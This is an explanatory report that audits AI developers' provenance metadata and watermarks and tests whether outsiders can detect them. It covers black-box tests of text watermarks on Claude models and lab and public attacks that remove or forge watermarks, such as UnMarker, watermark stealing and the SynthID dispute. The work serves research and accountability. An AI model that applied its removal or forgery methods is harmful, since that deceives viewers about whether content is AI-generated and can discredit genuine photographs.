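One model, ByteDance's Seedance 1.5 Pro, had no provenance metadata in any of its 61 clips, while every clip from the newer Seedance models had a signed manifest. One clip was enough to find the gap, and the other 60 showed that it was not a glitch. The reseller could have stripped the metadata, but that is unlikely because the newer models' manifests came through the same reseller intact. ByteDance probably added signing to its new models and kept selling the old one without it. A developer's claim about "our models" can hide this kind of gap.

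The census checked metadata but not invisible watermarks, and it included only one clip each from nine of the 19 models. Google's Veo 3.1 is missing because the service refused the requests, citing its terms of service. The results can also go out of date quickly. When TokenRhythm bought new clips from six of the models eight days later, one of them, Kling 3.0 Pro, had started adding a C2PA manifest, signed with its own certificate.

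### Meta's missing manifests

Indicator, an online publication that tests how platforms handle AI-generated content, made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI for an audit in March 2026. It reported that Meta did not seem to be adding C2PA's Content Credentials to images and videos from meta.ai, even though the company sits on C2PA's steering committee. Google was adding C2PA metadata more consistently than in Indicator's first audit in October 2025.

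In the September test, the image that Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues generated with Meta AI also had metadata marking it as AI-generated, but no C2PA manifest that the Verify tool could confirm. This is only one file, but two groups working six months apart reached the same result.

Meta may also add an invisible watermark, as it has said since 2023, but none of the four checks in September could read one from Meta. By signing the EU Code of Practice, Meta committed to using both a manifest and a watermark. Neither test can show a breach, because both came before the deadline for older systems. A new image from meta.ai could show one if it still lacks a manifest and the product has no exemption.

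### Google makes its visible mark optional

In August 2026 Google began letting users remove the visible watermark from content they generate, while keeping the invisible marks (Bonk, 2026, *Google Will Now Allow Users To Remove Visible Watermarks From AI Content*). Gizchina's *Google Finally Lets You Remove Gemini's Visible AI Watermark* (2026) reports that the option covers images, videos and music, and that both SynthID and the C2PA data stay in the file. Begeek's *Google autorise la suppression du watermark sur ses créations IA* (2026) adds that the option comes to the Gemini app and Flow, Google's video tool, before Search.

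Five of the nine systems with visible labels in the Maastricht study already worked this way, so Google is following a common practice. The EU AI Act does not obviously prohibit the change, because the duty to visibly disclose deepfakes falls on whoever uses the AI system to make them, not on its provider. The change makes the invisible marks more important, because viewers can no longer infer anything from the absence of a logo on a Gemini image.

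An outsider can check the C2PA part of Google's assurance by generating images with the visible watermark on and off and validating the manifest in each file. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues ran their test in September, when the option to turn the watermark off was a month old. Their Gemini files still had the watermark, so Google had apparently left it on by default.

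## Testing for a watermark without the developer's key

Copying a chatbot's answer into an email transfers only the words, leaving no metadata to inspect. The EU Code now commits signatories to watermarking free-form text above 200 tokens, and Anthropic announced that every Claude model released after 2 August 2026 would add a watermark to its text that users could not switch off. Anthropic also promised a public detection service, but it was not yet available in September, when Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) examined the announcement in *Watermarks Without Verification*. Until it is available, outsiders can test for the watermark only by examining the model's answers.

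### What the key holder counts

A language model writes one token at a time. It scores every token in its vocabulary, then draws one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be drawn. The green-list watermark, which *VOW* (Luan, Zhang et al., 2026) describes and builds on, changes the scores just before the draw. The software uses a secret key and the last few tokens to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then adds a fixed bonus to every green token's score. The lists change after each token because the preceding text changes. A long passage ends up with more green tokens than chance would produce, although no single word looks odd.

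Someone with the key can rebuild each list and count. Let T be the number of tokens in the text, G the number that were green, and γ the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Text written without the watermark should contain about γT green tokens, and the usual measure of surprise is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked 200-token passage would contain 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07. A passage with 140 green tokens therefore has z = 40 / 7.07 ≈ 5.7. An unmarked passage would contain at least 140 by chance about once in 130 million tries. The same coin-toss reasoning sets the threshold for a 48-bit image signature.

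Short texts are harder to test. If 70% of a text's T tokens are green, z is 0.4 × √T, so a 30-token answer with 21 green tokens scores only 2.2. About one in 47 unmarked texts of that length would score at least as high.

Detection also depends on the strength of the watermark. Luan and colleagues detected 99.4% of marked 200-token texts with their own green-list scheme, at a nominal false-positive rate of one in 100,000. SynthID-Text, which Google has used in Gemini since 2024 and on which Anthropic says it based Claude's mark, can run in a gentler setting. It draws several candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities and uses the key to choose among them in a knockout tournament. Nemecek and colleagues ran the open-source version in that setting on two open models. Using the key, at a false-positive rate of 1%, they detected 39% of the marked prose at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at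 400. On computer code they did barely better than chance, partly because code leaves the model few choices. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark.

These results come from a simple detector, and neither Google nor Anthropic has said how strongly it watermarks text in its products, so the companies' own detectors may do better. Still, the Code's duty begins at about the text length where the public version of this watermark is hard to detect even with the key.

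Without the key, an outsider can't distinguish green tokens from other words and can learn almost nothing from a single passage. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings*, try to address this by using a second model to amplify traces of the watermark, so that a tester can judge whether a text resembles watermarked text. This comparison presumably requires samples already known to be watermarked.

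An easier question is whether the model as a whole is marking its output. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (Phan, Dang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evidence about one item from evidence about a collection, where signals too weak to detect in one text can add up. An outsider can also have the model continue the same text thousands of times. If the key stays fixed, the same preceding tokens always produce the same green list, so the watermark favours the same words each time.

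### Three families and what gives them away

In *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) developed tests that require only prompts and the model's answers. They sorted the leading text watermarks into three families and looked for a side effect of each.

To test for a Red-Green (green-list) watermark, the tester asks the model to complete a sentence such as "I bought 3 3 3 3" with a random word from a list of four fruits. The tester uses ten verbs and nine digits, and sends each of the 90 combinations to the model 100 times. An unmarked model may choose one fruit more often than the others, and how often may depend on the verb, but it is unlikely to depend on the digit. Under a green-list watermark, the digits determine which words are on the green list, so the frequency of that fruit changes with the digit, whichever verb comes before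 it.

For each digit, the tester counts how many verbs show a clear shift in the same direction. The test score is the difference between the highest and lowest counts. The tester then randomly shuffles the 90 results 10,000 times and recomputes the score each time. The share of shuffles that score at least as high as the original is the p-value, the chance of getting a score that high if the digits made no difference.

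**Fixed-Sampling.** This family leaves the model's probabilities alone and replaces the random draw with a secret list of numbers, which the software reads from a random starting point. The same prompt from the same starting point always gives the same answer, so there are only as many possible answers as there are numbers in the list. The tester asks the model 1,000 times to continue "This is the story of" for 50 tokens. With a list of k numbers, the expected count of different answers after n requests is

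R(n) = k × (1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ)

With a watermark based on a list of 256 numbers, 1,000 requests give about 251 different answers. With a list of 2,048, they give about 791. An unmarked model should give close to 1,000.

**Cache-augmented watermarks.** The software stores the token sequences it has already seen and leaves the watermark off when one recurs. To test for this, the tester has the model repeat a random string and then choose between two fruits. The choices reflect the model's true preference while the string is in the cache, and the watermarked preference once the cache has cleared. A difference between the rates at which the model picks a given fruit in the two cases reveals the watermark.

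| Family | Side effect | Requests | Estimated cost, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-Green | Word choice shifts with the preceding digits | 9,000 | under $3 |
| Fixed-Sampling | Whole answers repeat | 1,000 | $0.28 |
| Cache-Augmented | Preferences differ between new and repeated text | 150 | $0.10 |

Gloaguen and colleagues tried the tests on seven open models, both unmarked and with various watermarks. In the median run, each test was positive only when the model carried a watermark from that test's family. However, the Red-Green test missed two of the eight green-list settings on Qwen2-7B, and the cache test detected the weakest setting on one Llama 2 model in only 56% of runs.

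Tests of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro produced nine p-values between 0.135 and 0.998, so they provided no evidence of a watermark in any of the three models.

Google introduced SynthID-Text soon afterwards, and Gloaguen and colleagues added it to their study. The Red-Green test reliably detected it on a Gemma model that they had marked themselves, provided the row of digits was exactly as long as the stretch of text the watermark uses. They found no sign of it in Gemini 1.5 Flash through the programming interface, which was consistent with Google's account, since Google claimed to mark text only in the Gemini app and website. They did not test the app or website because someone would have had to collect thousands of answers by hand.

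### Testing without guessing the family

These methods require a separate test for each family. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Can Watermarked LLMs be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?*, looked for one test that would cover them all. They ask the model two questions with similar answers, such as which country has a large population and which has a large area, and have it write a meaningless prefix like "D seven tiger" before answering. If a watermark depends on the preceding tokens, each prefix acts like a different key.

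Suppose that switching from one prefix to another makes "India" a more common answer to the first question. The second question should show the same shift if the model is marked, but not if it is unmarked, because the first shift would then be noise. Liu and colleagues used 50 prefixes and 10,000 answers, and scored how closely the shifts agreed, with 0 for no relation and 1 for perfect agreement. Nine unmarked open models averaged 0.03. The same models averaged between 0.37 and 0.85 with each of six watermarks that depend on preceding tokens.

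That version missed both fixed-list watermarks it was tested on. A second version, in which the model makes up its own random prefix, found all eight watermarks.

In November 2024, the researchers ran the second version on three GPT models and two Gemini models through their APIs. The scores ranged from −0.005 to 0.028. They concluded that none of the five models carried a watermark, but acknowledged that they had no way to confirm this. Both studies are now dated because the products they tested came before any legal duty to mark text.

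Liu and colleagues also designed a countermeasure, which may be the more lasting result. Their scheme picks at random between several keys, and each key has an opposite that shifts the probabilities by the same amount in the other direction. Over many answers the shifts cancel, so the tester sees the model's ordinary preferences. A single key and its opposite cut the first test's score from 0.42 to 0.05, but it took eight keys, counting the opposites, to bring the second test's score below their threshold for detection. Gloaguen and colleagues had found that rotating among three unrelated keys did not hide a watermark, presumably because unrelated shifts only partly cancel.

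Using more keys to hide the watermark also makes it harder for the key holder to detect. After another model had reworded the text, the key holder's detection score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.84 with one key and 0.70 with eight.

### Claude in September and November 2026

Anthropic's announcement gave testers what the 2024 studies lacked, a commercial model that its developer says is watermarked and that anyone can query cheaply. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) ran the Red-Green test on Claude Fable 5.1 in ten configurations, varying the digits, the word list and how requests were sent, and detected no watermark in any of them. The same test had detected the open-source SynthID-Text on a small local model with a similar number of answers.

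One possible reason is how SynthID-Text handles repetition. When a run of tokens comes up again, the software leaves the next token unmarked. The open-source code starts each answer with an empty record of past runs, so digits in the user's prompt do not count as seen. Desyatirikov changed this on the local model so that the record included the prompt. The watermark still worked in ordinary writing, but the test score dropped from 9 to 1, the same as for a model with no watermark. The model was copying the digits from the prompt, so the software treated them as a repeat and left the fruit that followed unmarked. More answers would not help, because there is no signal at that position. Whether Claude works this way is unknown outside Anthropic.

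Desyatirikov's first two repairs produced false alarms. The first described the digits, as in "twelve copies of the digit 3", so that the repeated digits never appeared in the prompt. It gave a positive result on a local model that had no watermark, because naming a digit in the instruction changed which fruit the model preferred. The second asked for two lines and compared the second choice of fruit when the digits repeated and when they changed. It worked on the local models, but on Claude it gave a strong positive for both Fable and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic did not list as watermarked at the time. The wording of the request had already changed the first line, before anything could repeat. Fable chose bananas 42% of the time under one instruction and 13% under the other.

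In the final design, the model reads a forty-digit number with spaces between the digits, writes it without the spaces, and then chooses a fruit. Nine versions of the number differ only in the last digit. Because the model writes the compact number itself, the text counts as new even if the software remembers the prompt. Desyatirikov wrote down in advance that a detection required a significant result for Fable, an insignificant result for Haiku, and no clustering of refusals on particular digits.

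The p-value was 0.0005 for Fable and 1.00 for both Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, another model not then listed as marked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and in the first round the refusals ranged from 78 for one final digit to 177 for another. A safety filter that removes some answers more than others could create a pattern that looks like a watermark. The result was inconclusive under the rules set in advance.

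By 8 November, Anthropic's support page also listed Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 as watermarked, so Desyatirikov sent both models the same prompts again and added two models that had been watermarked since launch. The table gives each model's spread, the gap between the final digits that most and least favoured its usual fruit, after allowing for differences between verbs.

| Model | Month | Listed as watermarked | Spread (percentage points) |
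|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | September | Yes | 57 |
| Sonnet 5 | September | No | 12 |
| Sonnet 5 | November | Yes | 47 |
| Haiku 4.5 | September | No | 7 |
| Haiku 4.5 | November | Yes | 13 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | November | Yes | 48 |
| Haiku 5.5 | November | Yes | 39 |

Sonnet 5 is the most persuasive case. It never refused, its spread roughly quadrupled, and the digits that made it choose its favourite fruit more or less often were largely the same as for Fable (a correlation of 0.86). Shared keys would produce that match, unlike a quirk of one model. However, Sonnet 5's p-value of 0.016 on the formal test fell in a range that the plan had classed as inconclusive. Sonnet 5.5 passed the test. Haiku 4.5 hardly changed, although Anthropic lists it as marked, and nobody has explained why.

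A large spread is weak evidence of a watermark by itself, because an unmarked model from the Qwen family had a spread of 59 points under the same prompt, more than Fable's. The evidence for a watermark is that Sonnet 5's results changed when its label changed, and this holds only if Anthropic altered nothing else in the model between the two dates. The comparison also depends on answers that someone happened to collect in September. It cannot be made for a model that has been watermarked since launch, because there are no earlier unmarked answers.

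No one is known to have repeated these tests on the 2026 text models of OpenAI, Google, Meta or Mistral. OpenAI might be a good candidate, since the EU is the only place where it extended its provenance work to text. If its text elsewhere is unmarked, a tester could send the same prompts from inside and outside the EU and get the kind of comparison that Sonnet 5 provided.

### What a negative result leaves open

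A positive result proves that a watermark is present, once the tester has ruled out patterns the model produces without one. A negative result shows only that the tester did not find any of the watermark families the test covers, in the product and at the point in the text that were tested. Ten results for Fable showed no watermark, although its developer says it was watermarked throughout.

A watermark can also be too weak for this kind of test to detect, and sending more requests does not necessarily help. On Desyatirikov's local model, SynthID-Text with one tournament round went largely undetected even with 1,000 answers per combination. With two rounds, ten answers per combination were enough to detect it every time.

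A developer may also turn the watermark off where the text is predictable. Nemecek and colleagues point out that no developer has disclosed whether it does this, or below what threshold. A positive result on prompts about fruit would then be no evidence that the same model watermarks its code. Gloaguen and colleagues built a watermark that works only after sufficiently unpredictable text. As they raised the threshold, their test lost power faster than the key holder's detector. They accept that a watermark based on an entirely new idea could go undetected by all three tests.

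The law also does not tie a developer to these families, since the Code allows equivalent methods. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, sorts the options for text into five groups, including logging and metadata. A statistical test of word choice would not detect logging or metadata.

A black-box test can support a developer's true claim that it marks its text, but it cannot expose a false one. Exposing a false claim requires a working detector. Protocols such as the one by Luan and colleagues would let an outsider check that the developer reports the detector's result honestly, but the developer would still have to run the detection service.

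### Averaging images

For images, the simplest method is averaging, which can work if the developer adds the same faint pattern to every image. The tester collects many images, filters out the main content of each, and averages what is left. The remaining detail differs from image to image and mostly cancels out, while the shared pattern stays.

For example, if the leftover detail varies by about 10 brightness levels at each pixel and the mark shifts the pixel by 1, the variation hides the mark in a single image. Averaging N unrelated images reduces the variation to about 10/√N, so with 10,000 images it is about 0.1, a tenth of the size of the mark.

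As with text, the pattern may not come from a watermark. Image generators can leave regular traces of their own, for instance when they enlarge a small internal picture to full size, and these would survive averaging too. To attribute the pattern to a watermark, the tester needs images from the same generator with the mark switched off. These are easy to get from open models but usually impossible to get from commercial ones.

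Newer designs defeat averaging by varying the mark with each image's content, key or hidden message. Averaging then cancels the mark along with everything else, much as it does with Liu and colleagues' mirrored keys. A tester who averages such images and finds nothing can rule out only a fixed pattern.

California's requirement for a unique identifier may push developers to vary the watermark between files, because at least the part that stores the identifier must differ. Developers also have a security reason to vary the mark, because anyone who recovers a fixed pattern can subtract it from an AI-generated image or add it to a genuine photograph.

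## Laboratory attempts to remove or forge watermarks

A watermark that passes every test of ordinary handling, such as cropping and compression, may still fail against an attacker, who can choose the most damaging change and keep trying. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark weak if it resists only a specified set of changes, and strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase it without seriously lowering the quality of the content.

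Developers' robustness claims are mostly about whether watermarks survive ordinary handling. At SynthID's launch, Google DeepMind (2023) acknowledged that it "isn't foolproof against extreme image manipulations". California's law also covers deliberate removal, since it requires hidden marks to be extremely hard to remove, as far as technically feasible.

### How researchers score an attack

An attack's result means little without knowing what access the attacker had. An attacker with the least access has only marked output and never sees the detector's results. Someone who can query the detector can check whether each change helped, and someone with its code and weights can calculate a damaging change directly. Having the same image with and without the mark also helps. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, Google's account of its image watermark, say such pairs make attacks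 much easier on marks that a developer adds after generation, as Google does.

Researchers then compare the detection rate on the same images before and after the attack. They keep the false-positive rate fixed, since lowering the detection threshold could make any watermark look robust.

Some studies instead report bit accuracy, the share of hidden bits that the extractor reads correctly, which is 50% for guessing. The attack in *MarkNull* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduced average bit accuracy across nine watermarking schemes to 53.14%. If every scheme fell to that level, a detector would find a 100-bit watermark with a threshold of 75 in fewer than one attacked image in 100,000. But the average would be the same if the attack completely erased eight watermarks and left the ninth with 78% bit accuracy, and a detector would still find that ninth watermark about four times in five.

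The attack also has to leave a usable picture. A common measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE)

where MSE is the average squared difference between the pixel values of the two images. At 30 decibels, pixels typically differ by about 8 brightness levels out of 255, and at 25 decibels by about 14. *InvisMark* (2024), which describes a Microsoft watermark, reports that the mark remained highly robust as long as the attack kept the PSNR above 30. Attackers could remove it, but only by pushing the PSNR down to about 25, which the paper treats as significant damage.

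Gowal and colleagues found that automated image-quality scores missed obvious flaws that human raters noticed, especially small ones. An attack study that relies only on these scores may therefore overstate how good its images look.

### Google's own figures for SynthID

For the main robustness test in their October 2025 paper, Gowal and colleagues watermarked 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection. They applied 30 edits that anyone can make with a phone or social media app, such as rotation, compression, colour filters and overlaid text. They set each detector's threshold to give an average of one false alarm per 1,000 unmarked images across the harshest version of each edit.

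| Watermark | Developer | Found after edits of random strength | Found after the harshest edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | Google | 99.98% | 99.72% |
| Watermark Anything | Meta | 90.6% | 83.4% |
| TrustMark-Q | Adobe | 79% | 69% |
| InvisMark | Microsoft | 70% | 60% |

Much of the gap comes from edits that move pixels around. After these edits, applied at random strength, the detectors found 41% of TrustMark-Q's marks and 61% of InvisMark's, but nearly all of SynthID-O's. All four did almost perfectly when the edit only laid text or a logo over the picture. The ranking therefore depends on the mix of edits. Google chose the mix, and it had trained SynthID on a wide range of image transformations.

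A false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 is also high for a large platform, and the main text reports no detection rates at lower false-positive rates.

Detecting a watermark is easier than reading the data in it. SynthID-O carries 136 bits. After the harshest combinations of edits, the detector still found 98% of the marks but read only 89.5% of the bits correctly, which is about 14 errors per image. These errors matter in California, where the hidden mark must convey a unique identifier or link to one. Developers can add error-correcting codes, which Google left out of this comparison, but the codes take up some of the 136 bits.

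SynthID-O is the version Google offers to partners, and the main text has no equivalent table for the version in Google's own products. OpenAI gets SynthID through a partnership, so the results may apply more to OpenAI's images than to Gemini's.

Gowal and colleagues say they trained SynthID to resist attackers and ensured it withstood weak "regeneration" attacks, in which someone uses another AI model to rebuild the picture. In the main text, they do not give a detection rate after any deliberate attack. "Achieving perfect security is impossible," they write, and they aim to make attacks as difficult and expensive as they can. Outsiders cannot easily test how well they succeeded, because only partners can use SynthID-O.

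The paper also describes the option of not watermarking pictures that are hard to mark invisibly, such as nearly uniform ones. If a developer does this, some of its images will have no watermark even though nothing has gone wrong, and any promise to mark every image will be false as worded.

### Attacks by outside researchers

In 2023, University of Maryland computer scientists broke all the image watermarks they could test and also inserted fake ones, according to the university's *Watermarks Aren't the Silver Bullet for AI Misinformation*. In 2024, the NeurIPS machine-learning conference held a watermark-removal contest, Erasing the Invisible, with one track for teams that knew which watermarking method they faced and another for teams that did not. The winners, Shamshad and colleagues, reported removing 95.7% of the marks with negligible loss of quality.

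The best-known attack since then is *UnMarker*, by Kassis and Hengartner of the University of Waterloo. They assumed an attacker who has only the marked image and cannot query the detector. They argue that a mark that survives cropping and compression can be embedded in an image in only a few ways, so an attacker can disrupt it without knowing the scheme. Kassis and Hengartner attacked seven academic watermarks, and afterwards no detector found more than 43% of the marks.

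United Nations University's *UnMarker the AI tool that exposes the fatal flaw in deepfake defense* wrongly treats any detection rate below 50% as no better than chance. At a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, a detector that guessed would flag only 0.1% of marked images, so a 43% detection rate would be far above chance. A positive result would still be strong evidence that the image was marked. The attack makes a negative result uninformative, because the detector now misses most of the attacked images.

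The widely quoted figure for SynthID is that UnMarker cut detection from 100% to around 21%. United Nations University takes it from an interview Kassis gave to The Register, and does not give the number of images tested or the false-positive rate. The University of Waterloo's own announcement, *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes*, is vaguer, reporting that the method worked more than half the time on different AI models, including SynthID. The two statements are consistent, but neither gives enough detail to repeat the test.

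Cao and colleagues tested an attack on SynthID in August 2026 and reported that it succeeded on all 20 images, with the Gemini app as the detector. If the images were a fair sample, the true success rate is at least 86% with 95% confidence. The result also depends on Gemini's answers reliably indicating whether the watermark is there.

*Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) reports that adding a second watermark to an image reliably suppressed the first across all eight methods tested, with far less visible damage than rebuilding the image causes. A small classifier could usually identify the original watermarking method from the image, so an attacker would not need to know it in advance.

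This could also happen without any attacker. If an app that runs on another company's model adds its own watermark to an image that already has the model developer's, the second watermark may erase the evidence that the developer kept its promise.

| Test | What the attacker had | Watermarks attacked | Result | Reported loss of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvisMark | Partial knowledge of similar models | InvisMark | Removed | Significant (PSNR about 25) |
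| Kassis and Hengartner | Marked images only | Seven academic schemes | At most 43% still found | Little |
| Kassis, in an interview | Marked images only | SynthID | About 21% still found | Little |
| Cao and colleagues | Marked images and a public image model | Nine schemes | Bit accuracy 53% on average | Not perceptible |
| Cao and colleagues | Marked images and a public image model | SynthID (20 images) | None still found | Little |
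| *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* | Marked images and a classifier | Eight schemes | Reliably suppressed | Less than rebuilding the image |

Apart from InvisMark's, these are all results that attackers reported about their own attacks. The attackers chose their own tests, as Google did, so these results have the opposite bias to Google's figures.

### The April 2026 dispute over SynthID

In April 2026 a software developer with the username Aloshdenny published code and said he had reverse-engineered SynthID. He claimed that he could strip the watermark from generated images and insert it into others, using signal processing and no inside access. Google's spokesperson denied that the tool could "systematically remove" SynthID watermarks, according to *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* (Weatherbed, 2026). Weatherbed had not tried the tool and could not vouch for it.

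Aloshdenny and Google disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Aloshdenny conceded that he had never managed to delete the watermark and could only keep the detector from recognizing it. That may be enough for someone trying to pass off an AI image as a photograph. Google's denial depended on the word "systematically", so it does not rule out that the tool works on some images. Weatherbed's report contains no detection rate from either side.

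Independent researchers could have settled the matter by running a large set of images through Google's dedicated detector before and after the attack, but in April it was not open to the public. The usual substitute was the Gemini app. Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* explains that Gemini looks for SynthID but also uses its own reasoning.

*Beyond Generation* (2026) neutralised SynthID in images from Gemini, removed the visible logo, and asked Gemini whether they were AI-generated. Gemini still recognised every image as AI-generated, apparently from other traces in the picture, which the removal process may have made more obvious. A tester who took Gemini's "yes" as proof that SynthID was present would have wrongly concluded that the attack had failed.

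A chatbot can also make the opposite error and state that it finds no watermark when its detector has found one or has not run. This makes the perfect score that Cao and colleagues reported harder to interpret.

Google opened the SynthID Detector to everyone on 7 October 2026 (Romero, 2026, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*). Outsiders can now run before-and-after tests, which they could not do in April. However, Google can update the detector at any time. Gowal and colleagues describe this as a strength, because an improved detector can handle new attacks on images already in circulation. But if a tester in December gets a different result from Aloshdenny's in April, the tester cannot tell whether Aloshdenny was wrong or Google has since fixed the weakness.

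Kassis and Hengartner assumed that an attacker could not query the detector, because companies were then restricting access to it. Now that access is open, an attacker can check each result with the detector, unless Google limits how often people may use it.

### Why a determined attacker should be able to win

Zhang and colleagues argue that the weakness is not in any particular watermark. Suppose a student has a marked essay from a chatbot. The student does not need the same essay without the mark. Any unmarked essay that would get the same grade will do. Zhang and colleagues therefore give each answer y to a prompt x a quality score, Q(x, y), between 0 and 1. They make two assumptions:

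- The attacker can judge quality well enough to tell whether a changed answer is at least as good as the original.
- The attacker can make small random changes, some of which preserve the quality, and a long enough series of them can lead from one good answer to any other.

The attacker makes a small change to the watermarked answer, keeps it if the quality has not dropped, and repeats. After enough steps, the result is effectively a random pick from all the good answers and no longer depends on the original or on the secret key that influenced it. The detector will therefore flag it only at the false-positive rate, as often as it flags content that never had a watermark.

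If a prompt has a million equally good answers and the false-positive rate is one in 1,000, about 1,000 of the answers count as watermarked. An attacker who ends up with one of the million at random gets an answer without the watermark 99.9% of the time. The developer could make more of the answers count as watermarked only by accepting more false positives. The argument does not depend on how the watermark works or on the attacker knowing anything about it.

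Choosing prompts with few good answers does not prevent the attack, because watermarking also depends on having many good answers to choose from. If a maths problem has a single correct answer in a fixed format, the attacker cannot change anything without spoiling it, but the developer cannot hide a watermark there either.

The assumption about judging quality is easier to accept, since checking an answer is usually no harder than writing it, and a chatbot can do the grading. It is less clear that small steps connect the good answers, or that the number of steps is practical. Zhang and colleagues give reasons to believe this but do not prove it for real text or images. The theorem also guarantees only an equally good answer. That is enough for the student, but someone who needs to keep the face and background in a particular picture has much less room to make changes.

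Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on three text watermarks, using the language model Llama 2. The average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the green-list scheme, and from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7 for the other two. All three averages ended up below 1.645, the threshold that allows 5% false alarms, and a stricter detector would require a higher score. GPT-4 then compared the texts before and after the attack on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference. The averages ranged from −0.07 to −0.09, a slight preference for the originals. Those quality scores cover only the texts on which the attack succeeded.

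Companies do not claim that text watermarks are strong in this sense. Google DeepMind (2024) says that thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce its detector's confidence in SynthID's text watermark. *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack* (Omidi, Dong and Wang, ICLR 2026) proves that one way of scoring a text, averaging over the rounds of SynthID-Text's tournament, becomes vulnerable as the number of rounds grows. It also reports a black-box attack that completely breaks the watermark. The result applies to Gemini and Claude only if their detectors score text this way.

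### What removal costs the attacker

The usual reply to the impossibility argument is that real attackers have limited time, skill and patience. Zhang and colleagues partly accept this, saying that weak watermarks will not stop a determined attacker but can still help to trace exact copies, keep AI output out of training data, and make misinformation or cheating harder. Many people who post AI images do not try to remove the watermark, so their images need only a watermark that survives ordinary handling.

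The computing power needed to remove watermarks is falling, however. United Nations University reports that UnMarker needs at most two minutes per image on a 40-gigabyte Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip. Cao and colleagues, who compared several attacks, found that UnMarker took more than ten minutes. They report that the fastest version of their own attack takes half a second per image and uses about 6 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many gaming computers have. Once someone publishes a working tool, others can use it with far less skill than its inventor needed.

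The risk of damaging the picture deters watermark removal less reliably than it used to. Removing InvisMark in 2024 greatly reduced image quality, while attackers in 2025 and 2026 reported little visible change. Those reports rest partly on automated scores, which can miss flaws that people notice.

A removal tool may also leave evidence. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) examined several types of removal method and found that each left a detectable signal, whether or not the original watermark was still there. The paper argues that an attack should count as successful only if the same image evades the watermark detector, stays faithful to the original, and passes a forensic detector's check for tampering. Cao and colleagues also built a detector for their own attack.

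By that standard, many of the successes in the table might count as failures. But a trace of tampering is weaker evidence than a watermark because it does not show which company's product made the image, or even that AI made it. Ordinary AI tools for sharpening or enlarging genuine photographs may well leave similar traces. Anyone relying on such a detector would need to know its false-positive rate on edited photographs, and the detector might miss images altered by newer removal tools.

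### Forging a mark

Removing a watermark lets an AI-generated image pass as genuine, whereas forging one can discredit a genuine photograph or make one company appear responsible for another's output. A watermark that resists removal does not necessarily resist forgery, so the two need separate tests. *Image Watermarking With Memory Across Reissuance* (2026) tests its own scheme for both, using about 13,000 images and an attacker who has the public software for writing and reading marks but not the secret key. It separately counts how often a genuine mark is no longer accepted as genuine and how often the verifier accepts a fake.

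*Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), by Jovanović, Staab and Vechev of ETH Zurich, is the landmark study for text. A green-list key favours certain words, so a large enough collection of a model's answers reveals much of what the key does. The researchers spent less than $50 on queries and, without seeing the key, could both forge and remove the marks of leading schemes with an average success rate above 80%.

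Attackers who learn a watermark from a model's answers are a problem for any company that sells access to the model, because customers can collect as many answers as they pay for. Using several keys makes the watermark harder to learn. The mirrored keys that Liu and colleagues designed would presumably do the same, though they would weaken the company's own detection. Sharing keys between models makes learning easier. Desyatirikov's results suggest that Claude Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5 may share theirs, in which case what an attacker learned from one might work for both.

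Forging an image watermark is easiest if the software that adds it is public, and *InvisMark* demonstrates a simple forgery under that assumption. Developers who keep the software private have to worry instead about someone copying the mark from one image to another. Gowal and colleagues say they trained SynthID to tie each mark to the content of its image, so that a copied mark should not work elsewhere. Their main text gives no success rate for copying attempts, and Aloshdenny's claim to have inserted SynthID into other images contradicts their account. Weatherbed's report contains no independent test of Aloshdenny's claim.

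Gowal and colleagues suggest accepting a mark only if the image also matches a fingerprint that the company stored when it generated the original. A forger who put a SynthID mark on a news photograph would then fail, because Google would have no record of the photograph. Outsiders would have to trust the company's account of what its records contain.

Some forgeries do not require breaking the watermarking system. Microsoft's report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) discusses "reversal attacks", which make authentic content look synthetic or synthetic content look authentic. Someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph could have an AI product make a trivial edit to it. If the product marks its edits as promised, the edited photograph carries a real watermark, and the developer's claim that AI made or edited it is true. Viewers who think the watermark means that AI invented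 the scene will not believe that a real event happened.

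## Checking the detectors that developers offer

Outsiders can usually detect an invisible watermark only with the developer's own detector, so they need to know how well it works. Anyone can run a basic check by making a file with the developer's product and uploading it to the detector, then uploading a file made without AI. Journalists and fact-checkers have run most of the known checks of this kind.

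### Thirteen companies and 243 tests

Indicator and the human-rights group WITNESS carried out the broadest check in August 2026, just after the EU and California laws took effect. Indicator calls it the first comprehensive census and evaluation of the tools. The researchers chose companies that cleared California's threshold at the time, a million monthly users, according to the web-traffic firms Semrush or Similarweb. The 13 companies were:

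- Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI
- Adobe, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI (for Grok)
- HeyGen and Synthesia, which make AI avatars
- ElevenLabs and Suno, which generate audio
- TikTok, a social platform with generative features

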